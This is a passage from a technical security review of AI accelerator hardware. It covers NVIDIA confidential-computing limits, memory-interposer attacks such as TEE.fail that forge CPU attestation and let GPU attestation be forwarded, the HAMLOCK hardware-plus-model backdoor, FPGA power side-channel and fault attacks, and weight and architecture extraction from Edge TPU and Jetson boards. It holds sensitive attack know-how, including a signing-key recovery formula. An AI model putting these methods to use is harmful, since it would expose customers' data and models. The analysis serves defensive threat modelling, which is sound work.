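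Buyers are most likely to be misled about NVLink. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, named NVLink and PCIe as links an attacker might tap and stated that everything entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted. The 2025 white paper acknowledges that Hopper's multi-GPU mode leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, calls this an explicit tradeoff between performance and security. It adds that tapping NVLink would be hard because analyzers for this proprietary link are probably scarce, the attacker would have to modify the circuit board, and the tap might cause errors that the customer notices. Even if these obstacles make tapping difficult, they don't protect the data from an attacker who overcomes them.

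Blackwell has encryption hardware for NVLink, but customers had to wait for the software. In August 2025, the white paper described confidential virtual machines with up to eight Blackwell GPUs, but that month's release notes (NVIDIA, 2025) limited each B200 virtual machine to one GPU. In another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption*, a user later confirmed that eight B200s worked with full NVLink encryption on the 590 driver. The white paper also describes automatic replacement of encryption keys during use, but the release notes list this as unsupported on Blackwell. Anyone assessing a deployment should rely on the release notes for its exact driver.

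### What the host can still see and do

Confidential computing blocks most, but not all, of the administrator's access to the GPU. Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's main 16 MB range of control registers four bytes at a time, or about 4.2 million reads. About 333,000 reads (7.94%) returned a nonzero value with confidential computing off, compared with 1,042 with it on. Some registers have to stay open for the provider to manage the card, but NVIDIA doesn't document what they all do, and the researchers asked it to explain why each is necessary.

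Gu and colleagues also found that the driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU's control processor but leaves most of their metadata in plaintext. A malicious host can see when the driver issues commands, and may be able to make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder some of them by changing the pointers that mark the next command. How long larger memory transfers take can reveal their size. None of this exposed prompts or weights, and the team reported it all to NVIDIA. They tested a single H100 per virtual machine, so the results don't cover Blackwell or the multi-GPU modes.

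A simpler risk comes from the GPU's developer mode. Confidential computing normally disables the performance counters, which closes the kind of leak that *NVBleed* exploited. Developer mode, which NVIDIA offers for debugging, keeps the encryption but turns the counters back on, and the host chooses the mode. It also marks the GPU as ready for work from the start, whereas in full confidential mode someone must do that first, normally after attestation. Attestation shows which mode is on, but a customer who skips attestation could run a service for months with the counters on.

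NVIDIA excludes denial of service from its threat model because a hypervisor can always disconnect the network or cut the power. Doing so destroys the GPU's encryption keys, so the attacker stops the service without obtaining the data. NVIDIA also excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". Gu and colleagues give as examples opening the chip package to probe its internal wiring or HBM, which is difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

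The white paper doesn't define where "basic" physical attacks end, but it lists a goal of preventing interposers on PCIe and DDR memory from leaking data. An interposer is a small board between a chip and its socket that observes or alters traffic, and DDR is the host's main memory. NVIDIA can meet this goal on PCIe but not on DDR, because protection there depends entirely on the CPU.

Lost performance is a weaker reason for leaving confidential computing off than it used to be. Jain and colleagues cite added latency of 10% to 20%, and Chrapek and colleagues measured a throughput loss of 4% to 8% on the H100. For eight-GPU B300 systems, NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises up to 98% of normal performance, although its table shows throughput losses between 1.0% and 7.5%. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* found a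 loss of 1% to 3% on well-configured B200s but 30% to 40% with unmodified serving software. An operator who tries the feature without tuning it may therefore reject it because of a slowdown that is mostly avoidable.

### Whether Blackwell encrypts its HBM

The benchmark paper states that confidential computing keeps weights encrypted in GPU memory, whereas Jain and colleagues state that Hopper and Blackwell control access to HBM but leave its contents in plaintext. The benchmark is weak evidence on this point because it measured speed and assumed the security guarantee without examining the memory.

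NVIDIA's documents support Jain and colleagues. The August 2025 release notes describe two Blackwell products in almost identical terms. The entry for the RTX PRO 6000, a card whose memory chips sit outside the GPU package, states that traffic between the GPU and its memory is encrypted. The entry for the B200, which uses HBM, does not. The white paper likewise describes the GPU decrypting incoming data as it moves into protected memory. It mentions keys that encrypt "GPU memories", which may have added to the confusion, but it describes no encryption of HBM.

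The best reading of these documents is that the B200 leaves its HBM unencrypted, though NVIDIA doesn't say so outright. This also fits the engineering, because an interposer could reach the RTX PRO 6000's memory wires but not HBM's. A threat model for a B200 should therefore describe the weights as plaintext behind an access barrier, exposed to anyone who can open the package without destroying it or who finds a flaw in the firmware that enforces the barrier.

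### Three attacks on the host's memory

Three attacks in 2025 targeted the CPU's side of the design, exploiting a difference between PCIe encryption and main-memory encryption. On recent server CPUs, memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. It also has no tag or counter to reveal that someone has restored an old value. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel's earlier design for PC chips was stronger but protected only 512 MB. Intel gave up the extra protection to support up to 1 TB.

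| Attack | Memory | Equipment cost | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under $50 | Limited access to the motherboard | Reading and changing data in Intel SGX; false attestation for AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | DDR4 | About $1,000 | An interposer on the memory bus | Forged attestation for Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | An interposer and control of the host's operating system | Forged attestation for Intel SGX and TDX; signing keys from AMD SEV-SNP |

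SGX is an older Intel TEE that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine.

Battering RAM alters memory traffic. In 2024, researchers at KU Leuven showed with an attack called BadRAM that a memory module can give the CPU false information about its addresses, and Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. Battering RAM's interposer gets past those fixes by behaving normally while the machine starts. The attacker later flips a switch, and the interposer redirects protected addresses to memory the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). The CPU then decrypts data that the attacker has moved or replayed. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, traces both Battering RAM and WireTap to memory encryption that doesn't check whether data is intact and current.

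WireTap reads encrypted memory traffic without altering it. The attacker builds a dictionary that matches each ciphertext to its plaintext value, which works when a memory location can hold only a few different values. Both WireTap and Battering RAM used Intel's third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4. In mid-2025, a buyer could still have hoped that newer servers were safe.

TEE.fail extended the listening attack to DDR5 on a fifth-generation Xeon and on AMD's Zen 5 processors. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from secondhand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. An earlier estimate had put the cost of such a setup at $170,000. TEE service providers had often argued that physical attacks need a laboratory and expensive tools, which is not true of this attack.

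The main target was the key that Intel machines use to vouch for their attestation reports. As in the ECDSA attack on Cloud Run, the way to the key is the signature's secret nonce, here called k. The program works through k a few bits at a time and picks an entry from a small table for each group of bits. With four-bit groups, for example, the table has 16 entries, and the attacker only has to recognize 16 ciphertexts. If k has 256 bits, 64 such steps reveal all of it. The published part of the signature, r and s, satisfies

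s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n,

where h is a hash of the message, n is a public constant and d is the private key. Once k is known, d is the only unknown:

d = r⁻¹(s·k − h) mod n.

One signature was therefore enough. On the AMD machine, the researchers extracted signing keys even from a version of OpenSSL written to avoid leaking secrets through its timing. AMD's newest processors hide a virtual machine's ciphertext from the hypervisor, but an interposer can still read it from the wires.

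The same method would not recover a model's weights. The CPU encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, and a block of weights could hold too many possible values for the attacker to build a useful dictionary. Text is usually too varied as well.

The attack as published also requires both physical access and administrator rights. Intel's TDX needs at least eight memory modules, and the interposer monitors one channel of 16, so the attacker has to change the host's operating system to bring the right data to that channel. Neither a technician without administrator rights nor a remote administrator could have carried out the attack alone. A dishonest operator has both kinds of access, and two employees working together could combine theirs.

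### How a forged CPU report undermines GPU attestation

None of the three attacks touches the GPU, but TEE.fail still defeats NVIDIA's attestation because a customer who wants to use a confidential GPU relies on two reports. The CPU's report identifies the software in the virtual machine and states that a TEE protects it. The GPU's report states that a genuine NVIDIA GPU is running approved firmware in confidential mode.

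Trust in the GPU report normally depends on an honest CPU report, which shows the customer that approved software is running in a real TEE. The customer can then trust that software to check the GPU it is connected to and set up an encrypted session with it. But someone with a stolen Intel key can sign a CPU report for an ordinary virtual machine, whose memory they can read.

The attacker still needs a GPU report. To stop attackers from reusing old reports, the customer sends a random number of at least 128 bits, which the GPU must include in the report it signs. This proves that the report is new but not where the GPU is, so the attacker can pass the number to a genuine GPU in another computer and send back its reply. Both reports pass, and the customer sends the model's decryption key to an unprotected machine.

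Chuang and colleagues demonstrated an attack on dstack, Phala Network's software for running containers inside TDX. They got two applications, a host for programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, to pass NVIDIA's attestation while running outside any TEE. They did this without breaking the GPU's encryption or extracting a key from NVIDIA's hardware.

NVIDIA's attestation service now checks the GPU's report together with measurements from the CPU's TEE. This should catch a customer's failure to check one of them. An attacker who can forge the CPU's part could still use a forwarded GPU report, unless the GPU's signature covers something that identifies the CPU it is attached to. Reviewers should ask a vendor how its product ties the two reports together.

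Replacing stolen attestation keys would be only a partial remedy. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose members share one master key inside SGX. They extracted a member's private key from memory and used it to obtain the master key without Intel's attestation key.

### What vendors and customers have changed

Chuang and colleagues expect interposer attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Intel told the researchers that a microcode update, the usual way to patch a CPU, can't change the memory encryption in existing processors. By contrast, vendors can use firmware and microcode updates to address the software flaws that researchers keep finding in TDX and SEV-SNP. Gu and colleagues list about a dozen papers on such flaws, including one on TDX from 2026.

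According to Chuang and colleagues, several blockchain projects have responded by checking where a server is. They are adding proof that the machine belongs to a known cloud provider, or accepting only individual CPUs known to be in secure buildings. These checks stop a stranger from attacking a server at home and then joining the network with a valid attestation, but they don't stop the cloud provider's own technicians. The customer therefore has to trust the operator again, at least for physical security.

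Blackwell also supports a newer way of connecting a GPU to a TEE, in which hardware encrypts the PCIe link directly, so the shared staging area is no longer needed. The CPU must support it too. This method speeds up PCIe transfers but doesn't change how main memory is encrypted, so it would not stop TEE.fail.

### Whether a TEE should withstand the operator

Intel and AMD don't dispute that the attacks work, but both consider such physical attacks out of scope. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research doesn't change this position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company therefore plans no mitigation, and refers readers to the table of threats in its SEV-SNP technical paper.

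The vendors justify excluding physical attacks on the grounds that they designed server TEEs for data centers, where the operator is responsible for locks, guards and staff. There, a TEE protects customers from a compromised hypervisor, a malicious administrator working remotely and other customers. These attackers can work from anywhere and reach many machines at once, while an attacker using an interposer must visit each server. The vendors also had to encrypt up to a terabyte of memory on each machine, and the stronger design did not scale to that size. On this view, the exclusion is a published limit of the product, and a customer who puts a TEE in an untrusted building is using it outside its intended purpose.

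Critics point out that customers use TEEs to keep the cloud provider from seeing their computation, and the provider is the party with physical access. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes TEEs as separating the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it and the customer who controls the data. Chuang and colleagues make a similar point about applications that adopt TEEs to avoid trusting an operator. In some of the blockchain networks they studied, anyone can add a server from anywhere, so the machine's owner is the most likely attacker.

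NVIDIA's marketing makes the gap harder to see. Its *Confidential AI Solutions* promises protection "even from the host infrastructure provider", and its white paper lists DDR interposers among the attacks NVIDIA aims to stop. But that protection depends on CPUs whose makers exclude those attacks from their threat models. A customer who read only NVIDIA's documents would reasonably conclude that the protection covers TEE.fail.

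The vendors' limits are reasonable for a large cloud with good physical security, but the critics are right that "protection from the operator" overstates what the product delivers. Treating the operator as several separate attackers in the threat model avoids the argument. With confidential computing and proper attestation, the company from the earlier example could tell its hospital customer that the system protects against remote administrators, barring undiscovered software flaws. It would have to list a technician who attaches equipment to the memory bus as an attacker it can't stop by technical means. If the hospital fears the provider as a whole, for example because a foreign government could compel the provider to cooperate, the hospital needs a different provider or its own guarded machines.

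### Tampering before delivery

A supplier has access to the hardware before the customer can check it. NVIDIA's defenses work well against someone who swaps a card or its firmware in transit. A fake GPU has no valid key, because the factory destroys every copy of a real chip's key except the one inside the chip. The GPU also runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and its attestation report contains hashes of the firmware and configuration, so altered firmware fails attestation.

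However, a hash of the firmware can't reveal an extra circuit in the silicon. A chip with a circuit added during design or manufacturing still receives a genuine key and produces a valid report. Attestation also covers only the components that participate in it. An interposer like Battering RAM's, which behaves normally at startup, could be installed in a server before delivery, and the GPU's report would not show it. Inspecting the memory sockets on delivery would be a better check.

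HAMLOCK, an attack design from 2025, hides a backdoor partly in a model and partly in the chip that runs it. The attacker alters the model so that a few neurons produce unusually large values when an input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small pattern in a picture. A hidden circuit in the chip detects those values from their highest bits and changes the model's final answer. Someone who inspects the model alone finds no complete backdoor, because the circuit that changes the answer is in the hardware.

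The attack assumes an adversary who can influence both the chip's design and the model. In tests on standard image-recognition tasks, it almost always produced the attacker's chosen result and barely affected ordinary inputs. The estimated overhead in chip area and power was as low as 0.01%, small enough to be hidden by normal variation between chips. These results are good evidence that the mechanism works for image classifiers on an accelerator designed by the attacker, but much weaker evidence of a threat to language models on commercial GPUs. On those GPUs, software assigns neurons to compute units, and the assignment can change with every update, so it would be hard for a fixed circuit to monitor the right values.

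Someone who holds an accelerator before delivery could sabotage it by aging it prematurely, without adding a circuit. Transistors slow down as they wear, and heat and high voltage speed up this wear. Chipmakers use the same effect to test chips' reliability. An attacker could run the accelerator under similar stress to use up part of its safety margin. The chip might then pass its acceptance tests and later begin to make the kind of error that a voltage glitch causes.

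An attacker who wears out a chip before delivery needs time with it, control over its voltage or temperature, and a way to keep the damage from being noticed on arrival. General wear would cause crashes and scattered errors, which could sabotage a model but wouldn't give the attacker control over its output. To make a model give one particular wrong answer, the attacker would have to wear out selected circuits and know which calculations pass through them. This is much harder than making a chip unreliable, and evidence that chips age under stress doesn't establish that it is practical.

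Most customers can't inspect silicon, so often their only honest option is to exclude malicious chip designers from the threat model. Where a wrong answer could be dangerous, an operator can run a sample of real requests on another manufacturer's accelerator and compare the results. Small numerical differences are normal, but a clear change in the answer would expose an aged chip. The comparison would catch a HAMLOCK-style backdoor only if the sample included a request with the trigger.

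## Neural networks on cloud FPGAs

On a shared FPGA, a co-tenant can carry out a power attack without touching the board, because circuits inside the chip can sense and disturb the power wiring that all users share.

Several experiments show that hardware-level attacks on neural networks work when two parties share an FPGA. However, the large clouds that publish their rules don't allow this sharing, because they give each customer a whole chip.

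### Sensing and disturbing the supply voltage

When circuits draw a current I, the voltage that reaches them falls by roughly

ΔV = I·R + L·(dI/dt),

where R and L are the resistance and inductance of the power wiring. The first term depends on how much current the circuits draw, and the second on how suddenly that current changes. Because the tenants share the wiring, one tenant's activity slightly lowers the other's voltage.

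Logic gates slow down when their voltage falls, so an attacker can estimate the voltage by timing a signal. In *Reliability and Security of AI Hardware*, Gnad, Gotthard and colleagues describe two kinds of sensor that do this. One is the ring oscillator, a loop with an odd number of inverters, which are gates that turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. The odd number keeps the signal flipping, and fewer flips in a given time mean a lower voltage. Ring oscillators are simple to build but take a long time to produce each reading.

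A time-to-digital converter (TDC) is a faster sensor that sends a signal down a long chain of delay elements and records how far the signal has traveled when the clock ticks. For example, the signal might normally pass 100 elements but only 97 during a voltage drop. Each element adds a delay of a few picoseconds, so the sensor can detect small changes within a single clock cycle. The attacker has to place and calibrate the chain carefully, or the reading gets stuck at its maximum or minimum.

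The voltage depends on the victim's data because a multiplier usually switches more transistors when its input has more 1s in binary, a count called the Hamming weight. Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026), in *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, point out that Hamming weight is a poor guide to a pixel's brightness. The brightness values 127 (01111111) and 128 (10000000) look almost identical, but their Hamming weights are 7 and 1. If all 256 brightness values are equally likely, knowing the exact Hamming weight provides only about 2.5 of a pixel's 8 bits of information. An attacker can still often make out shapes, because a large patch of one color produces similar readings throughout.

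To cause a voltage glitch, an attacker builds many circuits that draw a lot of power and switches them on together. The current then rises quickly (a large dI/dt), which makes the supply voltage drop. If one of the victim's calculations normally takes 9 nanoseconds and the clock ticks every 10, a drop that slows the calculation by 15% makes it take 10.35 nanoseconds, so it doesn't finish before the next tick.

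### Recovering a victim's images

Most of these experiments target the first layer of an image-recognition network. This layer slides a small grid of weights across the image, processing one patch of pixels at a time. A series of voltage readings is therefore a crude scan of the image, and the attacker knows which position each reading corresponds to.

*Power Side-Channel Attacks on BNN Accelerators in Remote FPGAs* (2020) used this method to recover handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28×28-pixel images. The victim was a binarized neural network, whose weights are all +1 or −1. The best recovered images had a correlation of 79% with the originals on local boards and 72% on Amazon's F1 cloud FPGAs.

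In the F1 attack that Gnad and colleagues describe, the victim processed the same image 6,000 times, and averaging the readings reduced random noise by a factor of √6,000, or about 77. The attacker then used a threshold to label each pixel as foreground or background. This yields at most 28 × 28 = 784 bits, which is enough to draw a recognizable digit, but thresholding would lose most of the detail in a photograph.

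The test conditions also favored the attacker. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021), a survey, notes that the attacker already knew the network's architecture and weights, and that the sensor had to be in the row of logic blocks next to the victim. A real service would also rarely process one customer's image thousands of times. On F1, the researchers controlled both circuits and placed them on one FPGA themselves, so the test shows that Amazon's hardware leaks information but not that a stranger could get a circuit onto a victim's FPGA to exploit the leak.

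Etim and colleagues moved on to photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. They used a PYNQ-Z2, a small development board, and a victim that processed 224×224-pixel images. The sensor took 2²⁰ (about a million) readings for each half of the image, or roughly 42 per pixel of the layer's output. The victim had to process the same image at least twice because the sensor's buffer could hold the readings for only half of it. Collecting the data for one image took about 33 minutes, mostly because the connection between the board and a computer was slow.

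The researchers tested the attack by giving the recovered Hamming weights of nine images to five kinds of classifier. The best classifier put four of the nine in the right category. For each of the six high-contrast images, at least one classifier chose the right category, although a real attacker wouldn't know which classifier was right. None recognized any of the three low-contrast images. In a software simulation with perfect Hamming weights and 50,000 images, the classifiers were right 59% to 74% of the time, so a better sensor might make the attack considerably stronger.

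The researchers obtained these results on a victim they had made easier to attack. They built only one filter of the network's first layer, slowed it to 25 MHz, and amplified the differences in power draw between pixels. They argue that better equipment could make the last two changes unnecessary, but they did not demonstrate the attack without them.

The on-chip sensor recovered real color only when the victim accelerator processed red, green and blue one after another. Many accelerators process the three colors in parallel, and the sensor then recovers only a grayscale image. The researchers used a separate AI model to add plausible colors to the grayscale images. On average, this brought the images no closer to the originals, and it made three of the five worse. The paper describes its results as the first full-scale color reconstructions of ImageNet images with an on-chip sensor, which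 overstates how much color usually leaks.

Victims can reduce the leak but not eliminate it. Gnad and colleagues retrained a digit-recognition network so that its power draw would depend less on the image, and they also streamed its weights in during the calculation. The victim's own classifier correctly labeled 65.75% of the images that the attacker recovered before these changes and 22.07% afterwards, compared with 10% for guessing. Streaming accounted for much of the improvement, since it reduced the figure to 38.70% on its own. The retrained network lost less than 1% of its accuracy.

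Etim and colleagues had less success with a defense that replaces each pixel value with one of a different Hamming weight. The defense reduced the victim's accuracy more than the attacker's, and an attacker who retrained on altered images regained some of the lost accuracy.

### Recovering the architecture and causing errors

Attackers who don't know the victim's architecture may be able to learn it from the same sensor. *Mercury* (2023) targeted the NVIDIA Deep Learning Accelerator, a published design that engineers can load onto an FPGA. The attacker runs many known networks on an FPGA, records their power traces, and trains a model to translate a trace into a list of layers. The model can then recover the victim's architecture from the trace of a single inference. The survey *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) describes an earlier attack on cloud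 FPGAs that reconstructed the architectures of the image networks AlexNet and VGG16 with high accuracy.

A network's layers look the same in a power trace on every run, so the architecture is the easiest secret to extract. This also removes the objection that the image attacks require prior knowledge of the architecture, since an attacker could learn it first and then use it to interpret the readings.

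*DeepStrike* (2021) demonstrated a fault attack on a PYNQ board set up to imitate a shared cloud FPGA. The attacker used voltage readings to recognize when the victim's network was running, then triggered voltage drops at chosen moments, without needing to know how the victim had implemented the network. The attack significantly reduced the accuracy of LeNet-5, a small digit-recognition network. Timing mattered because some layers tolerated the faults much better than others.

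The corruption was general rather than targeted. A glitch doesn't last, unlike a Rowhammer flip in a stored weight, so the attacker has to keep causing new glitches, which gives the provider more chances to notice.

None of these experiments tested an attack on a large language model. They show that power sensing can expose a small network's inputs or layers, but they provide little evidence of how well it would work on a system with billions of weights and many overlapping calculations.

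### Who gets the chip

AWS and Microsoft both rent out FPGAs, and their documents describe allocations in whole chips.

| Service | FPGAs per virtual machine | Checks on the customer's design | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS F1 | One to eight | AWS builds the final image, refuses certain loops and limits power | First generation |
| AWS F2 | One, two or eight | AWS builds and signs the final image; the system stops the design's clocks if it draws too much power | Current generation |
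| Azure NP | One to four | Microsoft validates the design and builds the final image | Retires on May 31, 2027 |

AWS's F1 and F2 machines both give each FPGA to one tenant at a time, as Etim and colleagues confirm. AWS described F1's FPGAs as "dedicated to the instance", and the smallest F2 machine has a complete FPGA, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 F2 Instances*. According to AWS's development kit documentation, each chip has one partition for AWS's management circuits and one for the customer's design, which leaves none for a second customer.

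Other providers are harder to assess. For example, an AMD case study describes how Alibaba uses AI on its F3 cloud FPGAs to screen images for harmful content, but doesn't establish whether different customers ever share a chip. Customers of smaller or less documented services should ask their provider about this.

The checks on designs would be only a partial defense if a provider introduced sharing. Customers can't load a finished configuration file directly. They submit a design, which AWS turns into an encrypted, signed image, according to its *Amazon FPGA Images (AFIs) Guide*. Microsoft's *FPGA attestation for Azure NP-Series VMs (Preview)* describes a similar process. Microsoft's service checks a design before anyone loads it. Although it is called attestation, it does not prove to a customer which hardware is running. One of its rules rejects designs that connect to the card's network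 ports.

On F1, AWS refused any design with a combinatorial loop, in which a signal can return to its starting point without waiting for a clock tick. A basic ring oscillator is such a loop. A reply in *Combinatorial Loop*, a thread on AWS's support forum, explains that the rule has no exception for harmless designs because the checking tool doesn't detect a circuit's purpose.

A TDC doesn't break this rule because its chain of delay elements doesn't form a loop. The researchers who recovered digits on F1 used a TDC, so at least that sensor evidently passed AWS's checks. AWS's *F2 Developer Kit Errata* doesn't repeat the ban, so it is unclear whether it still applies. A vendor would need confirmation from AWS before citing it as a protection on F2.

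According to AWS's *Amazon FPGA Image (AFI) Management Tools*, the system disables a design's clocks if the design draws more power than an F2 machine can reliably supply. This should stop sustained overloads, but a glitch needs only a brief surge, which might end before the limit takes effect. If tenants shared a chip and the provider stopped the clocks for the whole chip, one tenant could shut down another by deliberately drawing too much power.

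### Neighboring chips and the next customer

Other customers can still be part of the threat model when one customer rents a whole FPGA. The largest F2 machine has eight FPGAs and 192 virtual processors, and the smallest has one FPGA and 24 virtual processors, an eighth of each, so up to eight customers can presumably share one server.

Those customers use separate FPGAs, but the FPGAs may share PCIe connections and other parts of the server. In the 24-board trial, researchers used PCIe slowdowns to locate neighboring boards. These slowdowns could also reveal when a neighbor moves large amounts of data, such as a batch of images. This information is much coarser than an on-chip sensor's readings, and the trial didn't recover anything from a neural network. Providers should also consider the server's shared storage drives and main memory.

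The next customer to rent the FPGA is another possible attacker. According to its F1 documentation, AWS erases the chip's internal state and attached memory when a rental ends and before anyone reuses the hardware. On F2, the chip is already cleared when a new instance starts, and the clear command covers both internal and external memory. Clearing removes ordinary leftover data, including weights and images.

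Erasing data doesn't reverse physical wear. A transistor that holds the same value for many hours ages slightly differently from one that holds the opposite value, and a later customer may be able to detect the resulting difference in speed with a time-to-digital converter (TDC). Values that stay fixed for a long time, such as keys or weights built into the circuit, are more exposed than images, which change constantly. A customer can reduce the risk by moving secrets to different locations on the chip during the rental.

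### Whether to plan for shared FPGAs

Researchers who study shared FPGAs mostly acknowledge that the large clouds don't offer them. Etim and colleagues say that AWS's services don't yet allow their attack. They argue that sharing is likely to spread because a single customer often leaves much of an expensive chip idle. Academic groups have already built systems that divide FPGAs between users, and Etim and colleagues report that cloud providers are exploring the idea.

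The best argument for doing this research before providers sell shared FPGAs is that the flaw would be hard to fix afterward. A provider can change its placement rules in software, but the power wiring is part of the chip, so customers might use hardware for years that nobody could repair. The danger is also more than theoretical, since the F1 experiments measured the leak on a chip that a large cloud provider was renting out.

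The prediction that cloud customers would share individual FPGAs has not come true so far. Researchers recovered images on AWS's F1 in 2020, but when AWS released F2 in December 2024, it still gave each customer whole FPGAs. Microsoft is leaving this market and advises its NP customers to move to GPU machines. The published attacks also rely on small victim networks, repeated inputs and a quiet chip with no other tenants. These papers are not evidence that AWS customers can currently spy on each other's neural networks.

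The attacks are a reason for a provider considering shared FPGAs not to put unrelated customers on the same chip until it has tested its defenses against them. A customer who rents a whole F2 FPGA can exclude on-chip co-tenants from the threat model, citing AWS's allocation rule as the reason and reviewing the exclusion if the rule changes.

That exclusion doesn't cover circuits the customer brings in. AWS allowed F1 customers to include ready-made circuit blocks from other companies in their designs, as is common in chip design. A malicious block could contain a TDC or a power-hungry circuit, and it would share the chip with the customer's neural network even without a second tenant. The block would need a way to send out its readings to steal images, but not to cause errors. The attacker in this case is a supplier, and the customer can defend against it by inspecting the block's source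 code or refusing blocks that come without source code.

The shared-chip assumption can also be realistic outside the public cloud. A university or company that owns FPGAs may let several users load circuits onto one chip, perhaps using one of the academic sharing systems. Its threat model should include power sensing and voltage faults unless all the users trust each other.

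## Edge chips and accelerators owned by the attacker

An attacker who owns a smart camera can work on it for months without having to get past a data center's guards or a cloud provider's rules for sharing hardware. If the attacker ruins a few cameras, the work can continue on another of the same model, because they usually all contain the same neural network.

Published attacks on edge accelerators typically recover either the network's architecture or some of its weights, and the two differ greatly in value to a thief.

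### What a thief can do with the architecture or the weights

One layer of an image-recognition network might slide 64 filters across its input, each covering 3 × 3 pixels in 32 channels. A few settings define the layer's architecture, such as the number of filters, their size and how far they move at each step. The layer has 3 × 3 × 32 × 64 = 18,432 weights, and a network may have dozens of such layers.

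A thief who has only the architecture still needs data and computing time to train the network, and the result is an approximate copy. Potluri and Koushanfar's *SoK: Model Reverse Engineering Threats for Neural Network Hardware* distinguishes copies that do about as well as the original on its normal task from copies that give the same answers as the original on any input. Knowing the architecture helps with matching the original's accuracy, which is easier. Matching all its answers, including its mistakes, is much more realistic with the weights. Someone who has the weights can also search at home for inputs that fool the network, such as a pattern on a shirt that makes a camera overlook the person wearing it.

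An attacker can see a layer's burst of activity in a single recording, but may need millions of recordings to pick out the effect of one weight, because a weight affects one small step among many that happen at the same time.

### Layer settings from Google's Edge TPU

In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) recovered neural network architectures from the Edge TPU, a small accelerator that Google sells on its Coral boards. They removed the board's fan and heat sink, then used a motorized table to move an electromagnetic probe across the chip until they found the strongest signal. A high-end oscilloscope recorded the signal, and a separate instrument detected the start of the computation to align the recordings. The attack used professional laboratory equipment but did not require cutting into the chip.

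The attack compares the unknown network with networks the attacker builds. The researchers listed 5,528 possible settings for a layer, ran a small test network for each one on the TPU, and chose the setting whose recording best matched the victim's first layer. They then kept that layer fixed and repeated the process for the next one. Working layer by layer takes 11,056 test networks for two layers, while trying every combination would take 5,528², or about 31 million.

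The attack took about three hours per layer. At that rate, the 28 layers of MobileNet V1, a small image model, take three and a half days, and the largest network in the study, with 242 layers, takes a month. Across 18 networks, the attack recovered 99.91% of the settings on average, and it made no mistakes on 14 of the networks. In a typical error, it identified a layer of 965 nodes as having 963.

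The 99.91% figure assumes that the attacker correctly guesses some of the connections between layers. In 17 of the 18 networks, some layers combine the output of the previous layer with that of an earlier one, and an attacker can't tell from the recording which earlier layer it was. When a layer adds its inputs together, the researchers could find the source by setting the weights of the victim's layers to zero one layer at a time, but a real attacker would need a further attack to do that. This method didn't work when a layer joined its inputs end to end.

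The attacker also has to run test networks on the same kind of chip, which anyone can do on a Coral board. If the victim is a locked product, the attacker could buy a Coral board for the tests. But Kurian and colleagues used one board for both the victim and the tests, so it is unclear how well recordings from one device would match those from another.

The attack didn't recover any weights, so it threatens a company whose advantage lies in an unusual network design much more than a company that trained a standard design on valuable private data.

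### Weights from NVIDIA's Jetson boards

*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) recovered weights from two of NVIDIA's Jetson boards, which combine a CPU with a small GPU and often serve as the computer in a robot, drone or camera. The attacker in the paper knows the architecture, has a second board of the same type to practice on, and can record the device while it processes many known inputs.

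The attack works because a GPU can't compute a long weighted sum in one step. It builds the sum up from partial sums,

sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼ·xⱼ,

where x is an input and w is a weight. If the attacker knows the previous partial sum and the input, the weight is the only unknown. Suppose the previous sum is 4 and the input is 3. A weight of 1 gives 7, which is 0111 in binary, and a weight of 4 gives 16, or 10000. The first result has three 1s and the second has only one, so they should produce slightly different emissions. The attacker makes such a prediction for every possible weight and every recorded input, and keeps the weight whose predictions fit the recordings best. The practice board shows in what order NVIDIA's software adds the numbers and when each weight affects the signal.

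The researchers removed the heat sinks and placed a fine probe between small components beside the chip. Their oscilloscope took ten billion samples per second, and they found the attack needed at least five billion. They attacked EfficientNet-B0, a widely used image-recognition network.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each weight | 16 bits | 8 bits |
| Recordings needed | Up to 20 million | Up to 3 million |
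| Time to collect them | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to align them | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Analysis per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564, from the first two layers | 316, from the first layer |

EfficientNet-B0 has about 5.3 million parameters, so even the larger result covers less than 0.2% of the network. On the Jetson Nano, the main obstacle to copying the rest is computing time, because the attacker can reuse the same recordings for every weight. At six minutes per weight, the whole network would take one GPU about 530,000 hours, or 60 years. The work divides easily, so 1,000 GPUs could finish in about 22 days, for roughly $160,000 at an assumed price of $0.30 per GPU-hour. Horvath and colleagues consider a full copy beyond their own resources but within reach of a well-funded company or state.

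That estimate is probably optimistic for the attacker, because errors accumulate from layer to layer. To attack the third layer, the attacker has to know its inputs, which requires nearly correct weights for the first two.

Networks with 8-bit weights are harder to copy in full, although their first layer is easier. After the first layer, the Orin Nano adds four products in a single instruction, so the attacker has to guess four weights together, with 256⁴ (about 4.3 billion) possible combinations instead of 256. The researchers suggest choosing inputs that make three of the four products zero, but they have not shown that this works deep inside a network. Many edge devices use 8-bit weights to save memory and energy, and the Edge TPU requires them.

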